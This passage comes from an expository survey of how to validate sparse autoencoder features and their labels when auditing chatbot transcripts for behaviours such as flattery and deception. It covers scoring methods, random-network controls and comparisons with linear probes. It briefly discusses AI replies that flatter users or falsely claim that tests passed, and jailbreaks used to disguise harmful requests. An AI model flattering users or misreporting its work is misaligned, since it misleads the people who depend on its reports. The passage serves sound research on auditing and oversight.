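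Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random ones, so the patterns were really in the texts. But when the researchers replaced the neurons with randomly chosen directions in BERT's activations, both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 random directions), but the two-point difference gives no reason to think that neurons were more meaningful than random directions.

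This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences form clusters. The ten sentences furthest in any direction probably come from a few neighbouring clusters, and so resemble one another. Another collection of texts has different clusters at its edge, which produce a different but equally convincing pattern. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

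Sparse autoencoder features are generally easier to label than neurons, so the illusion may be weaker for them. The remedy is still to check a label on more than one kind of text, including the kind the auditor wants to study. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they wrote new labels from the chatbot replies they were comparing.

Reading only the strongest examples can also make a label too narrow. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature whose strongest examples concerned buffers, things that separate or protect. The weaker examples included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A label based on the strongest examples predicted with 74% accuracy whether the feature was active, compared with 93% for a label based on the whole range. This matters to an auditor who records each feature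 only as present or absent, because a weak activation on "Buffy" then counts as much as a strong one on "buffer".

Sampling the whole range can also make a label less accurate, although it produced better labels on average. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and a label describing them that way was 89% accurate. When the labelling model was also given weaker examples, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which was 54% accurate.

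### How automated interpretation scores a label

Those percentages come from automated interpretation, in which one language model writes a label and a second use of a language model tests it. Paulo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the language model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active.
2. They show Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages on which the feature is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Llama writes a label.
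3. They give a scoring model the label and 200 passages. The feature is active in 100 of these, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths. The other 100 are random passages in which it is inactive. The scoring model reads five at a time and decides which ones fit the label.
4. They compare these decisions with the feature's actual activity. The score is the share of correct decisions, and guessing would give about 50%.

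This version is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, tokens in the passages are marked, and the scoring model decides whether they fit the label. In an older method, simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection with Llama would cost $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

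In one experiment, the median detection score was 74%, and a quarter of the labels scored below 63%. Labels assigned to features at random had a median of 51%, so the real labels carried information. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted passages on which the features were active. Their ratings correlated with the scores from fuzzing (0.69), simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). These moderate correlations support using the scores to sort labels roughly, but not to decide whether a particular label is right. The same is true of the coherence scores that replaced human evaluation of topic models.

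Suppose a feature is labelled "praise" and the scoring model always judges correctly whether a passage contains praise. It finds praise in 80 of the 100 active passages and 5 of the 100 inactive ones. It therefore correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 80 + 95 = 175 of the 200 passages, a score of 87.5%.

An auditor would also want to know the feature's precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages with the feature active that contain praise, which is 80%. Recall is the share of passages containing praise in which the feature is active. To calculate recall, the auditor has to adjust for ordinary text, where the feature is inactive in a much larger share of passages than in the test. If the feature is active in 1% of 100,000 passages, praise appears in 800 of those 1,000 passages and in 5% of the other 99,000, or 4,950. The feature is therefore active in 800 of the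 5,750 passages containing praise, a recall of 14%.

The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only how often the inactive passages contain praise.

| Inactive passages that contain praise | Detection score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 90% | 89% |

The score changes by less than three points while recall rises from 14% to 89%. With only 100 inactive passages, the test usually couldn't distinguish the last two rows.

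Detection is good at catching labels that are unrelated to their features or fit only the strongest examples. It can also expose a feature with two unrelated meanings if the label covers only one. It is poor at catching labels that are almost right, because random inactive passages seldom resemble the active ones. If a feature detects praise for anyone but is labelled "praise for the user", few random passages will contain any praise, so the wrong label will still correctly predict nearly all the inactive ones.

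Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't establish whether a feature detects a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. They suggest choosing inactive passages from those that activate features with similar decoder directions, and point to earlier work in which many labels did not distinguish between such features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related check for "descriptive collision", which tests whether a label also fits unrelated features.

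Using fuzzing and detection scores together catches some further errors. One feature, labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", had a high fuzzing score of 0.90 but a detection score of only 0.43. It was active on "is" in certain kinds of sentence. The scoring model recognised a marked "is" as a linking verb, but the label was too vague to identify which sentences activated the feature.

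The 32-token passages also limit the method. Paulo and colleagues expect it to give poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts, and they leave those features for later work. A label such as "the assistant abandons its earlier plan" would need more than a sentence or two of context.

A low score may also mean that the feature has no short description. Paulo and colleagues found one that led the model to produce words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple property in common. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object to the assumption that every feature has a meaning of the usual kind. They examined which words each feature makes a model more likely to produce. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of words, though this share depends on where they set their cut-offs.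 Other features may affect the model's internal processing, such as by directing its attention to earlier words. An auditor measuring texts has little use for such a feature and can reasonably discard it, but a labelling model will usually describe it anyway.

### Texts that the feature misses

A direct way to look for misses is to check whether a feature is active on texts where it should be. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated such texts. For each feature, they collected 15 short examples that activated it, most of them among the strongest, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

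One test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features. Of the 1,347 tested features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. An auditor would normally trust these features. Sensitivity and interpretability were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Low sensitivity could mean only that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To test this, Tian and colleagues had people compare new texts with a feature's original examples, without knowing where the new texts came from. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real texts that did activate it. In most cases, then, the feature does seem to have missed texts that it should have detected. One known cause is absorption by narrower features.

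The 6% may not apply to all features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped being active when they cut the examples to short snippets. This removed nearly four fifths of the sample, and they think the remaining features may be simpler than usual. Ten texts is also a small sample for judging one feature. If the feature is active on five of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

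Tian and colleagues deliberately generated the texts without using labels. When they added labels to the prompt in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Leaving labels out avoids blaming a feature for a bad label, but an auditor needs to test the feature and its label together because the audit's conclusions rely on the label.

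One option is to generate some texts from the feature's examples and others from its label. If a "praise" feature is active on 45 of 50 texts modelled on its examples but only 15 of 50 written from the word "praise", the feature is fairly consistent but its label is too broad. Reading the 35 texts where it was inactive may suggest a better label, perhaps "effusive praise at the start of a reply". If the feature were active on only 15 of 50 texts in both cases, a better label would not help much.

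A feature can have high sensitivity on texts modelled on the examples and still have low recall. If all the examples are effusive, the new texts will be effusive too, so they won't show whether the feature misses quiet flattery. Texts written from a definition test this better, especially if the prompt specifies understated cases.

### What random networks can and cannot show

A good score may also have little to do with anything a language model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (transformers are the type of neural network behind current language models). They compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions of each that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They trained a separate autoencoder on the activations of each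 version and layer, then had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

They also included a control designed to fail, in which every occurrence of a word got a new random list of numbers as input. Two occurrences of "dog", for example, had unrelated inputs. No feature could track a word consistently, so the labels should have been worthless.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of features from the trained and random versions largely overlapped. The control scored near chance, so the scoring model was not simply approving everything. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

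A random network gives each word its own consistent input, and its random layers preserve some information about the word. An autoencoder can therefore still find a direction that corresponds to "watermelon". If the feature's label is "the word watermelon", a high score is correct because the label predicts where the feature is active.

Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature was active on a few different tokens or many. Features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

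Heap and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with the opposite result. In one, from 2023, automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In the other, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models of chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect language is unusual because many concepts correspond to words that appear rarely. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not have such a simple marker.

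The random-network results are a serious problem for anyone who takes a high score as evidence that a model has learned a concept. They matter less to an auditor who uses a reader model to measure text, because a feature that reliably detects a word has still detected something real in the transcript. But the auditor cannot infer from a high score that a feature labelled "praise" detects more than words such as "brilliant" and "great".

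Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the encoder's directions, which largely determine where features are active, at their random starting values. The second did the same with the decoder's directions. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

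Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each version of the autoencoder, then predict whether each feature was active on each of 100 texts, half of which activated it. The ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88. Some of the soft-frozen features had quite abstract labels, such as words for kindness and positive traits. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This part of the experiment was run once, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between runs.

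The 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds for their interpretation that near-random directions can produce good labels. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it, which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version also had an ordinary trained encoder. Since a label's score depends only on where the feature is active, the frozen encoder is the fairer test of labels, and its features did much worse.

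Korznikov and colleagues also address the objection that features may be meaningful in groups even if individual ones are not. They let a simple classifier use the five most relevant features for a concept instead of one. Ordinary autoencoders beat the best restricted versions by only 3 to 8%, which Korznikov and colleagues count as evidence against this weaker claim too. However, their description of the restricted versions as matching ordinary autoencoders is a little generous, because the ordinary ones were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on two practical tasks: finding a concept with a single feature and editing what the model says about a fact.

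The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than a rejection of the method, and proposes that new designs should beat the restricted versions by a clear margin. Auditors could add a control that takes less work by shuffling labels among features that are active on similar texts. If the label "praise" scores as well on the features for thanks and enthusiasm as on its own feature, the score does not justify choosing that label.

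### A repeatable score can still be wrong

Automated interpretability scores do well on reliability, but their validity is largely untested. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders, by running each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder and changing only the random seed. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the average. The gap between two single runs would have to be about 0.016 before anyone could be confident it was real.

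To check validity, Chanin trained autoencoders on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, for which the true features are known, and checked whether autoencoders with higher scores had recovered those features better. He could not include automated interpretability in this part of the audit because the artificial features are directions, with no texts for a language model to read and describe. The 0.5% figure shows that repeated runs give nearly the same average, but it is not evidence that the average reflects how meaningful the features are.

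Other tests in the collection failed when Chanin could check them, which is some reason for concern. One measures how well researchers can remove a misleading association, such as a link between being a doctor and being male, by switching features off. Researchers had been using this test to compare autoencoder designs, but at some settings, autoencoders that had recovered the true features better got lower scores.

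Even the reliability is limited to averages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, followed individual features on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open model, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

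Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation in scores due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in a single feature's score from run to run. The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every run, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor.

| What changed between runs | ICC of detection, Pythia-160M | ICC of detection, Apertus-8B |
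|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, but the top ten features from one random draw overlapped with the top ten from another only about as much as two random selections would.

This instability is compatible with Chanin's result, since the average stays the same if one feature's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 while another's rises from 0.70 to 0.95. People who compare whole autoencoders may need only the average, but an auditor's conclusion usually depends on a few particular features. Some of the instability may arise because many features have similar true scores, so small errors can reorder them. A low score on a different collection may also be correct, since some features are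 specific to, say, program code.

An auditor can reduce the noise by testing the features that matter on more passages. With a true accuracy of 85%, chance alone typically moves a score by about 8 percentage points when there are 20 test passages, and by 2.5 points when there are 200. Repeating the test with a fresh draw of passages also takes little work, and van der Ben and colleagues recommend it as the default check.

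Comparing the labels is not a substitute. Van der Ben and colleagues found that labels from different runs remained similar by automatic measures even when their scores varied a lot. This is mildly reassuring about Jiang and colleagues' labels, each written from only ten active and ten inactive phrases, because another sample might have led to similar wording. But such measures also rate "praise for the user" and "praise for a film" as similar, and the difference between them could change an auditor's conclusion.

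### Asking people to choose between labels

Ying and colleagues designed two tests of topic labels that could help with near misses, because people choose among several labels for the same text. In label intrusion, a person reads a document and picks out the one label of four that does not fit. The other three are the labels of the document's most prominent topics. In optimal label, the person picks the label that fits best, and only one of the four is the label of the document's main topic. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tests.

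They tried the tests on the senators' Facebook posts, comparing their own careful labels with cursory ones that assistants had based on word lists alone. For example, they chose "Student Loan/Debt" where the assistants chose "Economy", and "Drug Abuse" instead of "Prescription Medicine". Trained online workers completed 500 tasks for each combination of test and label set, then repeated them with similar results.

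| Test and alternatives | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion, intruder also about domestic policy | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Label intrusion, intruder about foreign or military policy | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Optimal label, wrong labels also about domestic policy | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Optimal label, wrong labels all about foreign or military policy | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The cursory labels did as well as the careful ones when the intruder came from a different area of policy, but worse when people had to distinguish related topics. A test with easy alternatives would not have shown that "Economy" is a poor label for a topic about student loans.

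People using the careful labels still missed the intruder 30% of the time among domestic topics, even though Ying and colleagues had chosen topics that they all found coherent and had named most consistently. They therefore advise less confidence in fine distinctions between the topics. This test, like their intrusion test for words, has no agreed pass mark.

Both tests need some changes to work for features. To run optimal label on the "praise" feature, an auditor would choose replies that activate it, from weakly to strongly, and show each with four labels. The three wrong labels should belong to features that have similar decoder directions but are inactive on that reply, perhaps "thanks", "enthusiasm" and "agreement". With 65,536 features to draw from, wrong labels picked at random, such as "legal disclaimers", would make the test far too easy. For replies with weak activations, people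 may need to see the active tokens marked, because the reply as a whole may be about something else.

Label intrusion would use three features that are active on a reply and one that is not. For "Brilliant! Add garlic", the labels might be "praise", "food" and "cooking instructions", with "thanks" as the intruder. The test can also reveal cases where a feature misses what its label describes. If "praise" is the intruder on a reply that subtly compliments the user, people will tend to pick one of the other labels instead. If this happens often, the auditor should check whether the feature is missing praise. Optimal label can't reveal such misses for the feature being tested, because it only uses replies on which that feature is active.

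Several existing tests of features resemble these but don't use labels. *SPINE* (2017), an early attempt to make word embedding dimensions sparse and readable, used the original word intrusion task on 300 of its 1,000 dimensions, with three people judging each. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapts the task to sparse autoencoders. A language model is given four texts on which a feature is active and one on which it is not, and has to find the odd one out. Both tests can show that a feature's examples belong together, but a feature could pass either test with a completely wrong label.

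Detection scoring presents one label with many texts, whereas Ying and colleagues present one text with several labels. Their method forces a comparison with the most plausible alternatives, which random inactive passages rarely provide. It is also affordable for the few features that support an audit's conclusion. Ying and colleagues paid workers $0.08 per task, so 100 tasks for each of 20 features would cost about $160, before fees and training time. An LLM judge could do the same tasks for less, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the labels.

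## Does a feature track a behaviour, or only its topic, wording or style?

A label can describe a feature accurately without naming the behaviour the auditor wants to count. People may agree that "praise" fits a feature better than "thanks" or "enthusiasm", but praise is not the same as flattery. Praise for a good essay is deserved, and a model can flatter without praising anything by calmly endorsing a false belief. Hedging and deception raise similar problems, because "may" often expresses justified doubt and a false statement is not a lie if the model had no way of knowing better. The auditor therefore also has to check whether the feature tracks the behaviour or something that usually accompanies it.

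### Talking about a behaviour and engaging in it

The most basic mistake is to confuse a text about a behaviour with a text that displays it. For example, an essay on flattery at the court of Louis XIV may mention flattery in every paragraph without flattering its reader. Ordinary dense embeddings make this mistake likely because they tend to place texts on the same subject close together.

Jiang and colleagues compared how well features and dense embeddings find texts with a given property. They used six collections of 10,000 texts, including chatbot replies, reasoning traces and short stories, with 30 to 50 queries per collection. A language model judged which texts had the property. The feature method finds features whose labels resemble the query, optionally reranks them with a language model, and ranks the texts by a weighted sum of those features' values.

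For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embeddings returned a text about loops and context memory getting corrupted. The features returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, repeating "de la peur et de la peur et". The reader model's training probably explains the difference. A model trained to predict the next token predicts a looping text much better if its activations register the loop, whatever the text is about.

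Jiang and colleagues chose this example from cases in which the features did better, so it isn't evidence of how well features usually perform. Across the six collections, the features generally matched or beat the embeddings. They did best on chatbot replies, reasoning traces and general web text, which are closest to the autoencoder's training data. In another test, 960 artificial news paragraphs varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. Features chosen for one of these properties sorted the paragraphs by it more precisely than embeddings did, because the embeddings kept sorting by topic.

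Features can therefore capture more than the topic. But a loop is an easy case because the repetition is visible in the words. Whether "Your plan is excellent" is flattery depends on the plan, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

### Changing one property at a time

A feature can also seem to detect a property because it responds to something else that happens to occur with that property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried features on 113 classification tasks, including telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature had an AUC of 0.82 on this task. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and human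 texts were more likely to end in a space. Another feature picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although it responds to strings of numbers.

An auditor can test this directly by writing matched texts that differ in only one property. Suppose the auditor collects 100 weak poems and writes four replies to each: calm praise, effusive praise, calm criticism and effusive criticism. (An effusive criticism might begin "What a fun subject! The rhymes don't work yet, though!") The table gives invented figures for the share of replies on which a "praise" feature is active.

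| | Calm | Effusive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 4% | 52% |
| Undeserved praise | 30% | 88% |

Changing criticism to praise raises the share by 26 points in calm replies and 36 in effusive ones, an average of 31. Changing the tone from calm to effusive raises it by 48 points in critical replies and 58 in praising ones, an average of 53. The feature responds to flattery, but more strongly to tone. An auditor who used it to compare a calm model that always flatters with an effusive model that never does would wrongly rank the second as more flattering, at 52% against 30%.

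To test whether the feature responds to the topic of flattery, the auditor could add calm, factual answers to questions about flattery and compare them with calm, factual answers about another topic, such as taxation. If the feature is active more often on the answers about flattery, it responds to the topic as well.

A stricter test for flattery is to keep the reply and change the poem. "This is superb" is a fair verdict on some poems and flattery about others. If a feature is active equally often in both cases, it detects only praise. No feature can pass this test if the auditor gives the reader model only the replies, because the two texts are then identical. The auditor can test a deception feature the same way, by editing a log earlier in the transcript so that the reply "All the tests passed" is true in one version and false in the other.

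In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used prompts of this kind to study a related property, a user's intent to do harm. They made harmless prompts that looked harmful by keeping the wording of harmful requests but changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request or rewriting it in capital letters. They also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals. Anything that responded only to alarming words would do badly on these prompts.

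Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend a similar comparison for measures based on embeddings. Their title refers to the habit of taking a convenient quantity, such as the distance between two embeddings, and renaming it "novelty" or "bias". In what they call counterfactual neutralization, a language model rewrites each text to remove the concept while keeping everything else, and the measure becomes the difference between the two scores:

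$$\hat{C} = f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{obs}}) - f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{\text{obs}}$ is the embedding of the original text, $\mathbf{e}_{\text{base}}$ is the embedding of the rewritten one, and $f$ is the scoring rule. With a feature, $f$ could be its maximum value. Suppose an effusive reply scores 1.9 before the rewrite and 1.4 after it, while a calm reply scores 0.9 and then 0.2. The effusive reply has the higher raw score, but the calm one has the larger difference, 0.7 against 0.5. The rewriting is the weak point, because a model told to remove flattery will probably tone down the enthusiasm too, so people would need to check a sample of the pairs. Li and colleagues do not try the method in their worked example.

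They do try a statistical test, which needs no rewritten texts. It first asks how well the unwanted properties $Z_k$, such as length and topic, predict the measure:

$$\hat{C}_i = \alpha + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_{k,i} + \epsilon_i$$

It then tests whether adding the measure to those properties improves predictions of the labels people gave the texts. Li and colleagues applied this to a score for gratitude, using comments people had labelled for emotion. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the variation in the score, but topic explained 78%. Topic, length and punctuation together predicted the human labels with an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised this to 0.983.

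Their own standard seems too harsh here in treating 78% as a warning that the score may be a stand-in for topic. Their topic variables came from word frequencies, and people mostly express gratitude with a few words such as "thanks", so the variables probably contained much of the concept itself. Matched texts that use the same words sincerely and sarcastically can separate a concept from its vocabulary, which a regression can't do. One comment the score got wrong began "Yeah thank you" and went on to call the other person ungrateful.

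Few researchers seem to run such tests. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that derive measures of social concepts from text, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. Eleven offered partial evidence, for example by balancing topics in the data. The review relies on judgement calls, and Li and colleagues suggest that future reviews use two independent coders.

### Why training does not separate a behaviour from its style

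Li and colleagues also argue that unsupervised learning cannot isolate a concept without further assumptions. Suppose each text has an amount of flattery $c$ and an amount of enthusiasm $z$, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centred at zero. The combinations $(c+z)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(c-z)/\sqrt{2}$ are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. Both pairs fit the texts equally well, so a program trained only on the texts may well learn a dimension that measures "flattery plus enthusiasm".

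This proof does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders, because the sparsity penalty differs between the two descriptions. A text with flattery but no enthusiasm is (1, 0) in the first description, with an $\ell_1$ penalty of 1, and (0.71, 0.71) in the second, with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours separate features when flattery and enthusiasm often occur apart.

But the advantage reverses when they nearly always occur together, because a single feature for the combination is then more efficient than two separate ones, as with the word "short" and the letter S. If chatbots in the training data usually flattered in an effusive tone, an auditor should expect to find a feature for effusive flattery. That feature would detect flattery well in similar chatbots but poorly in one that had learned to flatter calmly.

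### Does one feature cover every form of a behaviour?

Flattery includes complimenting bad work, agreeing with false beliefs and giving up a correct answer as soon as the user objects. These replies share little vocabulary, and there is no reason to expect one feature to cover them all. Some forms of flattery might not have a feature at all. Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. The figure for real behaviours could be quite different, but this result is a reason not to assume that the right feature must be among the 65,536 available.

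Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, because a depression scale should ask about most of the common symptoms. Low, Mair and colleagues adapt this requirement to text classifiers in *Text Psychometrics*. They used conversations from Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, and tried to detect 13 issues the counsellors had recorded, such as bullying and eating disorders.

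One of their measures compares each clause of a conversation with a single phrase for the issue and keeps the highest similarity, much as an auditor might take a feature's maximum over tokens. Its average AUC was 0.82, which many researchers would accept. Low and colleagues then tested it on words and phrases that clinicians considered highly typical of each issue. It recognised only 51% of them on average, with a range of 16% to 79% across issues.

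The two results are compatible because an ordinary test set contains mostly common expressions. A measure can miss "anorexia" and still have a good AUC if few people in the test set use the word. Low and colleagues also tried a version with many phrases per issue, which had the same AUC of 0.82 but recognised every typical expression. That perfect score is partly expected, because the measure's phrases came from the same clinician-approved list as the test. GPT-4o, given only the definitions and examples in a prompt, recognised 94% in a similar test based on Reddit posts.

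An auditor could build such a test for flattery by listing its forms and writing, say, 20 exchanges for each. Whole exchanges would work better than phrases, since flattery depends on context. If a feature is active on 18 of the 20 compliments but only one of the 20 replies that abandon a correct answer, the auditor can report the result as a rate of compliments or look for more features. Adding features helps cover more forms of flattery but also adds false alarms. Three features that each mark 2% of honest replies could together mark up to 6%.

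*Evaluating the construct validity of text embeddings with application to survey questions* (Fang, Nguyen and Oberski, 2022) applies the types of validity to whole embeddings instead of single measures. One of its tests, as Low and colleagues describe it, checks content validity by trying to predict a known property of a text, such as its length, from its embedding. If the prediction succeeds, the embedding contains that information. Low and colleagues object that this does not show whether a measure captures a representative range of expressions. A successful prediction also does not show that the one feature an auditor examines tracks flattery, because information about flattery could be spread over hundreds of features.

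### How features compare with trained classifiers

If the activations contain information about a behaviour, a classifier trained on labelled examples may detect it more easily than a feature can. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Comparing features with probes on known concepts tests convergent validity, and features have mostly performed worse.

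The largest comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), used 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in another sense. For the concept of hedging an investment, a text about garden hedges would be one example. Methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept. The averages below cover two layers in each of two Gemma models.

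| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 |
| Best feature, chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |

The last row shows the result for an auditor who searches the labels for a concept and uses the matching feature. This result is worse than it looks, because the concepts came from the labels of the same features. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the AUC to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under a different label. But anyone who has the 144 labelled examples can also train a probe, which did slightly better.

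The high score for word counts is a reason to be cautious about every result in the table. Wu and colleagues designed that method to exploit statistical regularities in text written by language models, and the positive examples probably contained many words that made them easy to identify. Subtle flattery would be harder for every method to detect. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the features' poor result to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and omit more abstract properties.

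Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, provide some evidence that the labels are to blame. They matched features to the tags people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, instead of using labels written by a language model. They then increased each feature's value to make the model write about the tagged subject. This worked much better than in *AxBench*, though not as well as asking the model to write about the subject. The evidence is indirect, because a feature that is good at changing what a model writes may not be good at detecting the same thing in a text.

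Kantamneni and colleagues gave features a better chance by letting a classifier combine up to 128 of them. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new texts. Adding the feature-based classifiers to a pool of five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average result, and this procedure selected them for 14 of the 113 tasks. They had expected features to help when examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, but found no average improvement in any of these conditions.

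Those classifiers used only the last token of each text, whereas Jiang and colleagues take a feature's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the maximum, on 60 of the datasets, features outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

When a feature disagrees with a reference, the reference may be wrong. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the majority rejected the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the feature did better than a probe trained on the original labels, probably because the autoencoder had not learned from the labelling mistakes.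 When a feature and a classifier disagree, an auditor should read some of the disputed texts before deciding which is wrong.

### Unfamiliar texts

Auditors often apply a feature to transcripts that differ from the texts it was tested on. Kantamneni and colleagues examined eight such changes, including translation and altered names, and features often performed worse under them than ordinary probes. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. It mostly tracks an English expression rather than the concept its label suggests.

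The study of harmful intent is more relevant to auditors, because intent is harder to recognise than a phrase. Smith and colleagues trained their classifiers on some jailbreaks and disguises and tested them on others. A linear probe was nearly perfect on both the training prompts and the new ones. No single feature could separate the training examples properly. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

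The autoencoder was first trained on ordinary text rather than chatbot replies, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and it too did worse on new prompts. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information useful for recognising intent, so choosing better features would not have fully solved the problem.

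Harmful intent is a property of the user's request, not the model's reply, so the result may not carry over to flattery or deception. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a feature labelled "deception" will work on a new model in a new setting. Partly because of these results, the team deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders. It kept them as a tool and found them useful for spotting flaws in its own data, where the harmful and harmless prompts had originally differed in formatting, for instance in how often they ended with a bracket.

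### Does it help that features are meant for discovery?

Peng and colleagues reply that such comparisons start from a known concept, whereas features are most useful for discovering unknown ones. A probe for flattery would not detect that a model has begun to end its answers with personalised offers of help, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for that. They also point to some recent positive results for features on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

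This is a good defence of sparse autoencoders, and the bracket example fits it well, but it covers only the first half of an audit. A feature may lead an auditor to suspect that model B gives up correct answers when users object. The auditor then has to count the replies in which it does so, and features have usually done worse than probes and prompted models on that kind of task.

Cost is a weak reason to report a feature count instead of using a probe. In *AxBench*, generating an example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. A probe can use the activations that the reader model has already computed for the autoencoder, so it adds almost nothing to the running cost. Most of the work is writing a definition and checking that the examples fit it, which an auditor who reports a feature count also has to do.

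A feature count could still be the better choice if the feature does as well as a probe on the transcripts in question, or if the auditor wants a measure that stays fixed over several years and that others can download. In either case, the auditor has to show that the feature passes the tests for this particular behaviour, and can't rely on Peng and colleagues' argument instead.

### What a model writes and what it does

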